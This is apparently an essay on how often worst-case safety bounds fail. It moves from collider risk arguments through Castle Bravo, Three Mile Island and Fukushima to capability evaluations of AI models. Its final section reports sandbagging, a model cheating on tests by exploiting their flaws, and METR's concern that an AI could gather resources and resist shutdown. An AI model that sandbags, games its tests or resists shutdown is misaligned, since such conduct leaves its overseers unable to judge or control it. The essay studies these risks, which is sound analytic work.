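"Probing the Improbable" estimates how often arguments are flawed, starting with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about one paper in 16,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The paper also cites hospitals, where staff get a drug's dose wrong perhaps 1 or 2% of the time even though a patient's life may depend on it. It suggests that risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic, but not by many orders of magnitude, and takes one mistake per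 thousand simple calculations as a reasonable figure.

Arithmetic is only one place to go wrong. The background theory may be false, or it may be true while the model built on it leaves something out. If errors of calculation are independent of the other two kinds:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

A long argument can go wrong at many steps. Dar and his co-authors took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a strangelet disaster at RHIC was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

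The collider literature contained a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because any observer will find that their own planet has survived, even in a universe where planets are often destroyed. They corrected for this with data on when planets formed, and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

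Ord and colleagues then asked how reliable the safety argument for the LHC would have to be. Suppose society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the probability that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it is, must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one such argument in 10,000 were seriously flawed, which they considered generous, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for so low a figure without further argument. They concluded that the 2008 report should not be the final safety assessment, and that people from outside physics should help estimate the missing quantities.

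### The risk that remains if the argument fails

It is hard to share their confidence in the 0.15% figure, because the result depends almost entirely on P(X given not A), and they acknowledge that hardly anyone has any idea what value to give it. The table holds the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths among 6.5 billion people |
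|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

Which row is right depends partly on what counts as a flaw. If every slip counts, flaws are common but mostly harmless. Tegmark and Bostrom, for example, found a real gap in the reasoning about RHIC, but the estimated risk was still tiny after they repaired it. If only errors that destroy the whole case for safety count, flaws are much rarer, but the risk when one occurs is higher. The rates of retractions and dosing mistakes are closer to measuring the broad kind of flaw, so combining them with the risk from the narrow kind gives too high a total.

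The risk also depends on which other reasons to expect safety still hold if the argument fails. If the mistake is in the calculation about white dwarfs, a disaster still requires strong gravity at LHC energies, black holes that do not evaporate, and some way for them to lose their charge. Multiplying invented odds of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 for these conditions gives one in a million, which brings the total risk to two in a billion, twice the reported risk. But if the mistake is in quantum theory itself, we also lose the reason to think stable black holes are unlikely, because it comes from the same theory.

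Critics worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it. But physicists could describe how a stable black hole would cause a disaster. That justifies a probability above zero but does not help much in choosing between one in a thousand and one in a million. The LHC's record doesn't help either, because colliding protons since 2009 without disaster was overwhelmingly likely at either level of risk.

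A narrower claim survives, which is that no calculation can establish a risk as low as one in a billion unless there is separate reason to think the activity is safe even if the calculation is wrong. Ord and colleagues apply the same test to their own paper. Even a reader who thinks their argument is 90% likely to be wrong should raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

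### When a second argument helps

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the total risk substantially. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is one in a thousand, the second argument lowers the added risk from one in a million to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for combining arguments in this way. Their arguments about the evaporation, charge and slow growth of black holes each address some of the doubt that the others leave.

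The gain largely disappears if the arguments share an assumption, as with the two emergency pumps that shared a fuel tank. Suppose the shared assumption has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, and both arguments fail if it is. Both then fail about one time in 10,000, and the added risk is one in ten million, a hundred times higher than with independent flaws. Further arguments that use the same assumption hardly reduce this risk.

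Some shared premises are harmless. The Earth and white dwarf calculations use the same theory of how matter falls into a black hole. If that theory understates the growth everywhere, the Earth is in more danger than it seems, but white dwarfs would also die sooner, so their survival becomes stronger evidence. An effect that slowed growth only in very dense matter would weaken the argument, because white dwarfs could then survive even if the Earth would not. Giddings and Mangano considered whether radiation from the infalling matter might push the rest away. They found good reasons to think it would not, but could not be certain.

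Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, noticed a similar link in the safety case for RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues had theoretical reasons to think that strangelets were harmless, and they also cited the Moon's survival. The lunar argument depends on theory too, because it assumes how fast strangelets move and how easily they break up. If the theory of strangelets is wrong, those assumptions may also be wrong. The revised review accepts that both the lunar and supernova bounds can fail under sufficiently unlikely assumptions. For instance, a strangelet that lasted much longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but not long enough to reach a star, would have no effect on supernovae and might still be dangerous on Earth.

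Independence also depends on who does the checking. Mangano helped to write both the main technical paper on black holes and the official review that relied on it, so the review is not much of a check on the paper. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second plays devil's advocate by trying to show that the danger is real. Kent had already taken much the same role as the second team in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He explains there that scientists normally ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, which is sensible in ordinary research but alarming when the hypothesis is that the world could end.

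### What counts as an acceptable bound

Kent's main complaint in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) was that nobody had asked how small the risk needed to be. He took the bound from supernovae, a chance of catastrophe of at most 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years, and multiplied it by the world's six billion people to get up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, because most people prefer to avoid gambles with enormous losses. The head of CERN's panel called this multiplication "absurd".

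The first version of the RHIC review derived several bounds from the Moon, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were, and said that even a chance of about one in 10,000 of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers removed the phrase, tightened their weakest bound to one in 100,000, and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. They now based their case on theory. Kent thought this scientifically adequate, but complained that Brookhaven had used the original version to reassure the public and was still directing readers to it in 2003.

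He later suggested how the mistake arose. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, practically zero. But if the chance of a disaster were one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be only one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain disaster but only weak evidence against a one-in-10,000 risk, which would still be unacceptable. To reject a risk with 95% confidence, the expected number would have to be three rather than one, which makes the bound three times weaker.

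Kent looked for a standard in British rules on radioactive waste, which limited the yearly risk of killing a handful of people to one in a million. Scaled up to the whole population, that limit becomes about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or about 10⁻²² if future generations count. He added that the bounds were not estimates and that the true risk may well be zero.

Others at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser standard, which would accept any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, around one in a billion per year. Kent replied that the existence of a danger people cannot avoid does not justify exposing them to one they can. He gave more weight to the objection that he had ignored the benefits of the research. He agreed that they might justify taking a risk, but said the laboratories would then have to argue that the risk was worth taking, whereas they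 had told the public that it was negligible.

His standard is very hard to meet under the formula for flawed arguments. If an argument has one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ requires the risk given a flaw to be below 10⁻¹¹. No published argument is reliable enough to meet such a limit by itself. Either the limit is too strict, or people who run colliders must rely on a background belief that colliders are safe, which no safety review can supply.

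### Inquiry and public relations

Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to take part in judging it. In June 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was harsher. He described the RHIC review as public relations, in contrast to LA-602, the report on igniting the atmosphere, which he considered a real inquiry. He argued that physicists could no longer admit to any uncertain danger, because merely asking the question threatened the funding of their whole field. In his view, an honest assessment would require a classified project and a report written for scientists, which the public would not see for fifty years.

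Several readers disputed the explanation. One thought secrecy had little to do with it, because Teller and his colleagues could mention remaining risks knowing the military would pay for their work anyway, while the RHIC reviewers had no such assurance. Others thought secrecy would remove a check on scientists' honesty, and that voters would have to fund research without being told its dangers. Even an honest secret report would not settle which risks society should take. Another reader observed that physicists who had spent years getting a collider approved would be biased whether or not their report was public, and contrasted them with the physicists who wrote LA-602, who were supposedly not committed to the bomb tests. That contrast overstates the LA-602 group's impartiality, since Teller badly wanted to build a hydrogen bomb.

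People also disagreed about whether the question deserved a study. One commenter argued that physicists were entitled to treat the strangelet story like any other prophecy of doom. Yudkowsky answered that both cases had crossed the threshold for careful analysis, which is much lower than the threshold for a ban.

The incentives he described are real, and they limit what a reader can learn from a reviewer's tone. If the reviewers would have written that disaster was "firmly excluded" whatever they had found, the phrase is not evidence of safety. But an outsider can check the collision rates and the assumptions about strangelets. Kent found the problem with the "comfortable margin of error" by doing the calculations, and he would have found it just as easily if the reviewers had had no interest in RHIC. He attributed the problem to confusion and did not accuse them of bad faith.

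Incentives matter more for the parts of a review that outsiders cannot see, such as which scenarios the reviewers left out and how hard they looked for their own mistakes. A reader who suspects bias there should raise P(not A), the probability that the safety argument is wrong. The suspicion does not justify raising P(X given not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, because reviewers' bias has no effect on whether strangelets are stable.

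## How worst-case bounds have failed

No collider accident has ever tested a collider safety argument, so nobody knows how often such arguments are wrong. Safety arguments for bombs and reactors have failed, and three of the best-known cases are the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011. The Castle Bravo forecast mainly failed the first of the four conditions for a sound bound, because forecasters left out a mechanism. Analysts missed the worst combination at Three Mile Island and chose an input that was not pessimistic enough at Fukushima. An incorrect danger limit, which violates the remaining condition, also played a small part at Fukushima.

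### The yield of Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. A neutron that hits lithium-6, the lighter form of lithium, produces tritium, which fuses readily with the heavy hydrogen. The designers counted on this reaction and treated lithium-7, about 60% of the lithium in the bomb, as inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium. The extra tritium caused more fusion, and the neutrons from that fusion split more of the uranium around the fuel. The bomb released 15 megatons, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes 10 of them to the uranium.

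The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb are usually said to have expected 6 megatons and got 15. Whether a bound failed depends on whether the expected figure was a maximum or only a prediction, and sources describe it differently. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) calls 6 megatons the "maximum predicted yield". The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives an expected range of 4 to 8 megatons, so the actual yield was nearly double the estimated maximum. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7 megatons and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6, both simply as predictions.

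In *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) reviewed the records of the military and civilian task force that ran the test, and disagree with the first two accounts. At the task force's request, the designers had calculated a most probable yield and, in their words, an upper limit "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". They sent both figures by radiotelegram eleven days before the test. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the designers thought the yield could be as high as 15 megatons. The task force used the upper limit to protect people and the most probable yield to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led its scientific group, had already set the safe distances for aircraft using his own upper limit of more than 15 megatons.

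Kunkle worked for Los Alamos and Ristvet for a defence agency, and their report defends the task force on several points. But a message sent before the test is better evidence of what the designers thought than a later summary. The 6 megatons was therefore most likely a best estimate. It was too low by a factor of 2.5, but the actual yield was barely within the upper limit. That limit held by luck if the designers had left lithium-7 out of it too.

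In *Which Future?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2026) uses the test as a warning about the dangers that advanced AI might uncover, and is glad that physicists were wrong about lithium-7 rather than about the nitrogen in the atmosphere. But the two calculations were of different kinds. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only a reaction rate for nitrogen that was certainly too high, not the true rate. If the bomb's designers had treated lithium-7 the same way, they would have assumed that it reacted as readily as the size of its nucleus allowed, and their estimate would have been far above 6 megatons. They could also have measured the reaction, since a small accelerator can produce the fast neutrons it needs.

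### The fallout forecast

The forecast of where radioactive debris would land was the bound that failed. The task force had little experience with large explosions at ground level, so it made three of its usual assumptions more pessimistic.

| Assumption | Earlier value | Value for Bravo |
|---|---|---|
| How long significant fallout continues | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Smallest particle that matters | 100 micrometres | 70 micrometres |
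| Extra width on each side of the fallout area | 10° | 15° |

The change in particle size alone doubled the area that the task force declared dangerous. Even so, the forecast showed no harmful fallout on the inhabited atolls.

All three allowances applied to a column of debris 24 km wide that ended at the base of the stratosphere, about 18 km up. The forecasters expected debris above that height to stay there, or to fall so slowly that it would be harmless by the time it landed. At the rate they considered normal, about 1.5 km per hour, a particle takes 12 hours to fall 18 km. The 12-hour allowance, which was meant to be generous, therefore covered only debris from below the stratosphere.

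In fact the cloud rose to 35 km and was 120 km wide within ten minutes. It carried pulverised coral, and some of the particles that landed on Rongelap Atoll were half a millimetre across. Dangerous fallout reached the atoll's uninhabited northern islands, 180 km from the explosion, within five hours. To arrive that soon from the stratosphere, it must have fallen at more than 3.5 km per hour. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. In the reconstruction that Kunkle and Ristvet favour, about 90% of the fallout came from the head of the cloud, which the forecast had left out.

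The unexpected yield made the fallout worse, but fallout would probably have reached the islanders anyway. Union, a 7-megaton test in the same series, produced a cloud 29 km high that was 72 km wide after ten minutes and still growing. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even if Bravo's yield had been only what its designers expected.

There had been some warning. After the 10.4-megaton Mike test in 1952, searchers could account for only about 5% of the debris. The forecasters thought the rest was probably still in the stratosphere, although it could also have fallen into the sea where nobody was looking. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported possible fallout from the stratospheric part of the cloud. The task force agreed that it should not assume without proof that debris would stay in the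 stratosphere. It kept its rule that high-altitude winds must blow away from inhabited islands, but otherwise treated stratospheric fallout as an academic question.

Lieutenant Colonel Lulejian, an Air Force officer, later claimed that anyone who had scaled up the fallout from a small Nevada test would have cancelled Bravo. Navy scientists had done this calculation months before Bravo, and their results also placed the inhabited atolls well clear of the danger. An ocean survey would have been more useful. The task force did one after a later test in the same series, collecting water samples over a large area east of Bikini, and found a broad pattern of fallout consistent with a source in the stratosphere.

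### A small leak at Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, according to *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (Kemeny, 1979). John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, chaired the commission President Carter appointed to investigate the accident.

The normal supply of water to the plant's steam generators had stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators mistook a high water level in one part of the system for a sign that there was too much water overall. They cut the flow, and about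 half of the core melted.

A leak like this releases water much more slowly than a severed 30-inch pipe, but it can still uncover the fuel if nobody replaces the water. Two hours after shutdown, the fuel in a reactor of that size still gives off about 28 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away roughly 12 litres of water every second.

The regulators' rules already covered small leaks and the failure of one piece of emergency equipment, but they did not require a calculation in which operators, misled by their instruments, turned down working pumps. A large break is usually the harder case if the emergency pumps keep running, but a small leak can also destroy the core if operators turn the pumps down. A small leak is also more likely to mislead operators because the pressure falls slowly. However pessimistic its assumptions about decay heat and steam, the analysis of the largest break did not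 cover a small leak combined with reduced pumping.

WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor risk study, came closer. It estimated that a break between half an inch and two inches wide would happen about once in 1,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as a large break. American power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by March 1979, which gives about one chance in three of such a break by then, even without counting stuck valves. The study also accounted for human error. It assumed that an operator would act wrongly nine times in ten five minutes after a large break, but only one time in ten after half an hour. It gave less weight to the possibility that operators who had misunderstood the problem might go on doing the wrong thing for hours.

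The President's Commission found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concentrated on large breaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size and how likely they were. The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that coolant would keep escaping until the operators closed a second valve. Physics Today reported that the President's Commission blamed people more than equipment for the accident, but did not hold the operators solely responsible.

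Analysts could have found the problem beforehand. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, stressed in his separate *Supplemental View* that people had known about this kind of accident, analysed it and predicted it before 1979. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. The fuel survived because they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at only 9% power.

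### The tsunami heights at Fukushima

The estimates below come from the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). The main buildings of the four reactors that the tsunami hit hardest stood on ground 10 m above the local reference sea level, and the pumps that supplied seawater for cooling stood at 4 m.

| Date | Tsunami height | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | The 1960 tsunami from Chile, as measured at a port 50 km away |
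| 2002 | 5.7 m | A standard method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers |
| 2007 | 4.7 m and about 5 m | Disaster plans of two prefectures |
| 2007–2009 | About 15 m | A trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The standard method with newer data on tides and the sea floor |
| 11 March 2011 | About 15 m | The wave that arrived |

The 1966 figure was the height of a past event with no margin added. Engineers elsewhere commonly took the largest earthquake on record, increased its magnitude, and assumed it would happen at the nearest possible place. The designers at Fukushima took neither of the last two steps. Their earthquake records also went back only about 400 years, and a disaster that happens once in 10,000 years has about a 4% chance of appearing in a record that short. Elsewhere around the Pacific, Chile had an earthquake of magnitude 9.5 in 1960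 and Alaska had one of 9.2 in 1964, but Japanese scientists still did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible.

The 2002 method appeared more cautious. Analysts simulated many tsunamis, varying the position, depth and angle of the fault, and kept the highest wave. But the method used a fixed list of places where an earthquake could start, based on historical records, and the list omitted the stretch of the Japan Trench opposite the plant. Varying the other inputs could not make up for that omission, just as wider angles and smaller particles could not correct the fallout forecast. Fukushima is therefore also partly a case of a missing mechanism.

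The trial calculation, which other accounts date to 2008, did assume a magnitude 8.3 earthquake in that stretch. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and released about eleven times as much energy, so the close agreement between the calculated and actual wave heights was partly luck. The calculation still showed that the main buildings could flood.

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), thus had the right answer at least two years before the accident. It thought the result needed further study and, with other power companies, asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the method. The review was still going on when the wave came. The IAEA reports that TEPCO took no interim precautions and that the regulator did not require any. TEPCO had raised the motors of some pumps in response to the 6.1 m estimate but had not protected the emergency generators. Floods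 had already affected nuclear plants at Le Blayais in France in 1999 and at Madras in India in 2004.

The danger limit was also wrong. The earthquake lowered the ground at the plant by about 0.66 metres, so the buildings stood at roughly 9.3 metres when the water arrived. This made little difference when the wave was 15 metres high, but even a 9.5-metre wave would have flooded a site that everyone thought was safe up to 10 metres.

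The shaking also exceeded the estimates. At Unit 2, the strongest east-west acceleration was about a quarter higher than TEPCO had calculated in 2008, yet inspectors found no sign that shaking had seriously damaged the safety equipment. Japanese engineers had designed the buildings with a large margin against earthquakes, and a building that shakes somewhat harder than planned usually stays up. But floodwater only slightly above ground level can pour into the buildings and stop all the generators.

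The Onagawa plant, 120 km to the north, had started with an even lower tsunami estimate of 2 to 3 m, but its owner built it on ground 14.8 m high, and its reactors shut down safely in 2011. So Onagawa's protection came at first from a larger margin rather than a better forecast. The natural ground at Fukushima was 30 to 35 m high, but TEPCO had dug away more than 20 m of it, partly to reach firmer rock and partly to reduce the cost of pumping seawater.

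### Why containment pressure has two worst cases

A single calculation cannot always be pessimistic for every purpose. When a large pipe breaks in a reactor, steam fills the containment, the strong building around the reactor. The pessimistic assumption is high pressure when calculating whether the building is strong enough, but low pressure when calculating how well the core is cooled.

The emergency water has to rise through the hot core, where some of it turns to steam. The steam must escape through the pipes and out of the break before more water can come up. At low pressure the same mass of steam takes up more room, so it has to move faster to get out, meets more resistance and holds the water down, which keeps the fuel hot for longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressure in the building could be anywhere between 2 and 3.8 atmospheres. Steam takes up nearly twice as much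 space at 2 atmospheres as at 3.8. An analyst who uses 3.8 for both the walls and the fuel has a sound bound for the walls but an optimistic calculation for the fuel. A figure in the middle would not be the worst case for either.

The same conflict affects assumptions about equipment. Containment buildings have water sprays that condense steam and reduce the pressure. To test the walls, the analyst should assume that a spray pump fails. To test the fuel, the analyst should assume that all the sprays work, as Appendix K requires, because a failed pump would make the result less pessimistic.

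In general, if H₁ is the load on the walls and H₂ is the temperature of the fuel, the analyst has to show two things:

the greatest value of H₁(x), over all x in A, is less than L₁;

the greatest value of H₂(x), over all x in A, is less than L₂.

The inputs x that maximise H₁ usually do not maximise H₂, so each danger limit needs its own search for the worst case. People should be suspicious of an input described as "conservative" if nobody says which limit it is conservative for.

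Tsunamis also have two worst cases, because the sea often draws back before or between waves and may leave a plant's pumps with no water to take in. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi therefore used a lowest level of 1.9 m below the reference level as well as a highest of 3.1 m above it. Similarly, assuming that fallout debris stays in the stratosphere is pessimistic for the rest of the world, because the debris spreads around the globe before it comes down, but it was the most optimistic assumption available for the islands near the test.

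### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

People remember these three cases because they went badly. If they were the only failures among 30 bounds tested by events, the failure rate would be 10%, but among 3,000 it would be 0.1%. Nobody has listed all the bounds that engineers have relied on, so the true rate is unknown.

Some bounds held even in these three disasters. If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, Bravo's yield stayed within its upper limit. The containment at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radioactive material. At Fukushima, the earthquake design worked, though the flood protection failed the same afternoon. These successes get little attention because no harm came from them.

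Some failures also go unnoticed. Fukushima's tsunami figure of 3.1 m was wrong for 45 years before a tsunami exceeded it, and if the reactors had closed in 2010, it might have been counted as a success. Many bounds have never been tested. No power reactor has ever had a complete rupture of its largest cooling pipe, so the calculations for that accident cannot be counted as successes or failures.

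Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Before the Castle tests, the task force's weather officer, Commander Elbert Pate, warned that hydrogen bombs might cause lasting disturbances in the weather. Plank rejected that theory in the same letter in which he reported possible fallout from the stratosphere. He was right on both points, and the tests had no significant effect on the weather. A commander who had cancelled tests after every warning would therefore have cancelled them over a danger that did not exist.

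The cases still show what kinds of mistake careful people make. In two of the three, the analysts varied their inputs pessimistically but missed the danger because it came from a factor they had not varied.

### Which remedies suit which errors

Experiments are the best protection against a physical mechanism that a bound leaves out. Measurements with fast neutrons would have shown how lithium-7 behaves, and a survey of the ocean in 1952 might have found Mike's missing debris. In 1956 American aircraft finally flew through the clouds of large explosions at ground level, and measured radiation in the head 5 to 10 times as strong as in the stem. Experiments are less helpful for events that are rare and too large to stage. Nobody can produce a magnitude 9 earthquake, so geologists have to look for traces of old ones and learn from similar coasts elsewhere.

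Independent reviewers are more likely to notice an assumption that everyone inside a project shares, such as a fixed list of earthquake sources. But at Fukushima the company already had a second opinion, the trial calculation, and responded by asking for another study. A review protects people only if someone has the authority to demand precautions while experts still disagree. The IAEA recommends that plants regularly reassess their hazards and act promptly on the results, which Japanese rules did not require before 2011.

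When a worst-case input may not be pessimistic enough, analysts can assume conditions beyond the design basis and work out what fails first. They do not need to agree on how likely those conditions are. At Fukushima, assuming a wave higher than the supposed maximum would have drawn attention to the generators, and watertight rooms or a few generators on higher ground would have cost much less than raising the whole plant. For Three Mile Island, analysts could have assumed that the operators misunderstood what was happening and worked out how long they had to find out.

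A probability model would not necessarily have worked better. The IAEA notes that the probabilistic studies of the Fukushima plant did not consider flooding inside the buildings and made optimistic assumptions about how well people would manage an accident. If analysts overlook an event when they calculate a bound, they are likely to leave it out of an event tree as well.

Layered protection, which nuclear engineers call defence in depth, is the only one of these remedies that can work against a danger nobody has thought of. The containment at Three Mile Island did not depend on anyone predicting the stuck valve or the operators' mistake. But the layers must not all be vulnerable to the same cause. Fukushima had separate equipment for normal operation, disturbances and accidents, and the flood disabled equipment at all three levels at once. The containment buildings were still standing, but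 without electricity the operators could not cool them or easily release the pressure, and the containments of all three operating reactors failed.

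## Upper limits on what an AI system can do

The firmest bounds in the earlier cases rested on a physical limit, such as the size of a nitrogen nucleus. Nobody has found a comparable limit on the abilities of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and for some years they mostly argued that new models were safe because the models did badly on tests of dangerous skills.

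*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an inability argument as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to. It is normally part of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is shut down.

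### The steps of the argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides an early template for safety cases about cyberattacks. The developer first names a harm as a combination of attacker, method and target. In the paper's main example, someone without technical expertise uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

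The developer then lists the capabilities the attack requires, in this case finding weaknesses and exploiting them, and chooses test tasks for each. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. A practice system is usually easier to attack than a real power grid. Under the template, developers should start with the least sophisticated attack that would do serious harm, since a model that cannot help with that is unlikely to help with anything harder.

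The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Testers try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, connect it to software that lets it take a long series of actions, and train it further on examples of success. They should stop only when more effort brings little improvement. The effort required depends on the attacker, with much more needed for a nation state than for a novice.

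Finally, the developer compares the scores with a threshold. Suppose, hypothetically, that novices solve 10% of the challenges alone and 20% with the model, while apprentices solve 40%. The developer concludes, with a twofold margin, that the model does not turn novices into apprentices.

Let E be the set of everything an attacker could do to get more out of the model, s(e) the score that results from effort e, and T the threshold. The argument requires that:

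the greatest value of s(e), over all e in E, is less than T.

Each test gives the model's score for one kind of effort, and another kind could score higher. The best result so far therefore puts a lower limit on the model's ability, whereas the argument needs an upper limit. Without a physical ceiling, an AI developer has to rely on the judgement that attackers will not do much better than the testers, and on a margin in case they do. In the invented example, a new technique that raised the score by half, to 30%, would leave it below the threshold, but one that tripled it would not.

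### Where the steps can fail

The template has difficulty meeting the first condition for a sound bound, a complete list of mechanisms. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which experts can list from experience, and novel ones, which they cannot. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release and taking the model offline if necessary. This is sensible, but it limits the harm only if someone notices the attack in time. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

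Elicitation corresponds to the second condition, truly pessimistic inputs. Some attackers may have better material than the testers, such as a government's private database of software flaws. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than it could. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be able to do this. They suggested training the model on correct answers as a check, but acknowledged that such training can fail to bring out an ability the model has.

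The worst combination is hard to find because the model is only part of the attack. A skilled attacker who builds automated software around the model may achieve more than one who types questions into a chat window, so the template calls for both kinds of test where both are relevant. Abilities can also interact, so a model that scores below the separate thresholds for finding and exploiting flaws might still be dangerous to someone who can use each ability to make up for weaknesses in the other.

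The remaining condition, a correct danger limit, requires knowing what a test score means in practice. Goemans and colleagues want developers to set thresholds by measuring how real people perform, but volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than criminals. Developers who want to release a model also have an incentive to choose tasks it does badly on.

Testing a model on easier tasks can mislead, because what is easy for people may be hard for a model. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, noted in 2025 that these systems could solve many hour-long programming problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Failure on an easier task is therefore reassuring only if the harder task requires the same ability.

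### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download, retrain and run privately. Tests of the models as released would have revealed little about the worst case, because an attacker could train away their refusals. OpenAI also could not withdraw the models once they were released.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to do what the attacker would do, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the model access to a web browser, and trained it on the tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges by writing and running code.

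They then compared the retrained models with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with other companies' open-weight models. In both fields, the retrained models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below "High", a level of dangerous capability in its safety rules. They might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and agreed that the larger model did not reach High.

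This is much closer to a worst-case bound than a test of the ordinary model would have been. OpenAI used its own training methods and software, which few attackers could match in 2025. But the weights will remain public while training methods improve, so an attacker in 2028 may be able to make the model more capable than OpenAI did. The conclusion also assumes that OpenAI was right to place o3 below High. If o3's tests missed something, the model being weaker than o3 would be less reassuring.

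The comparison with other open-weight models supports the claim that this release adds little risk, but it does not set an upper limit on the total risk. If ten companies in turn each release a model slightly more capable than the last, the tenth model may still be far more dangerous than the first.

### METR's projection to April 2026

METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version built for programming, that November. It was concerned that AI might speed up AI research more than tenfold, or might acquire money and computers and keep running while people tried to shut it down. METR considered both outcomes very unlikely to result from GPT-5 or modest improvements on it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it concluded that the overall risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI models developed over the next six months was very low, provided existing trends continued.

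METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR then checked whether this figure might be too low. The model had cheated in 14 of 385 runs, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test, and METR had scored those runs as failures. Counting them as successes raised the horizon to about 3 hours 48 minutes. Also leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes. Letting the model generate more text helped little beyond a certain point, and the model did worse with OpenAI's own Codex software than with METR's.

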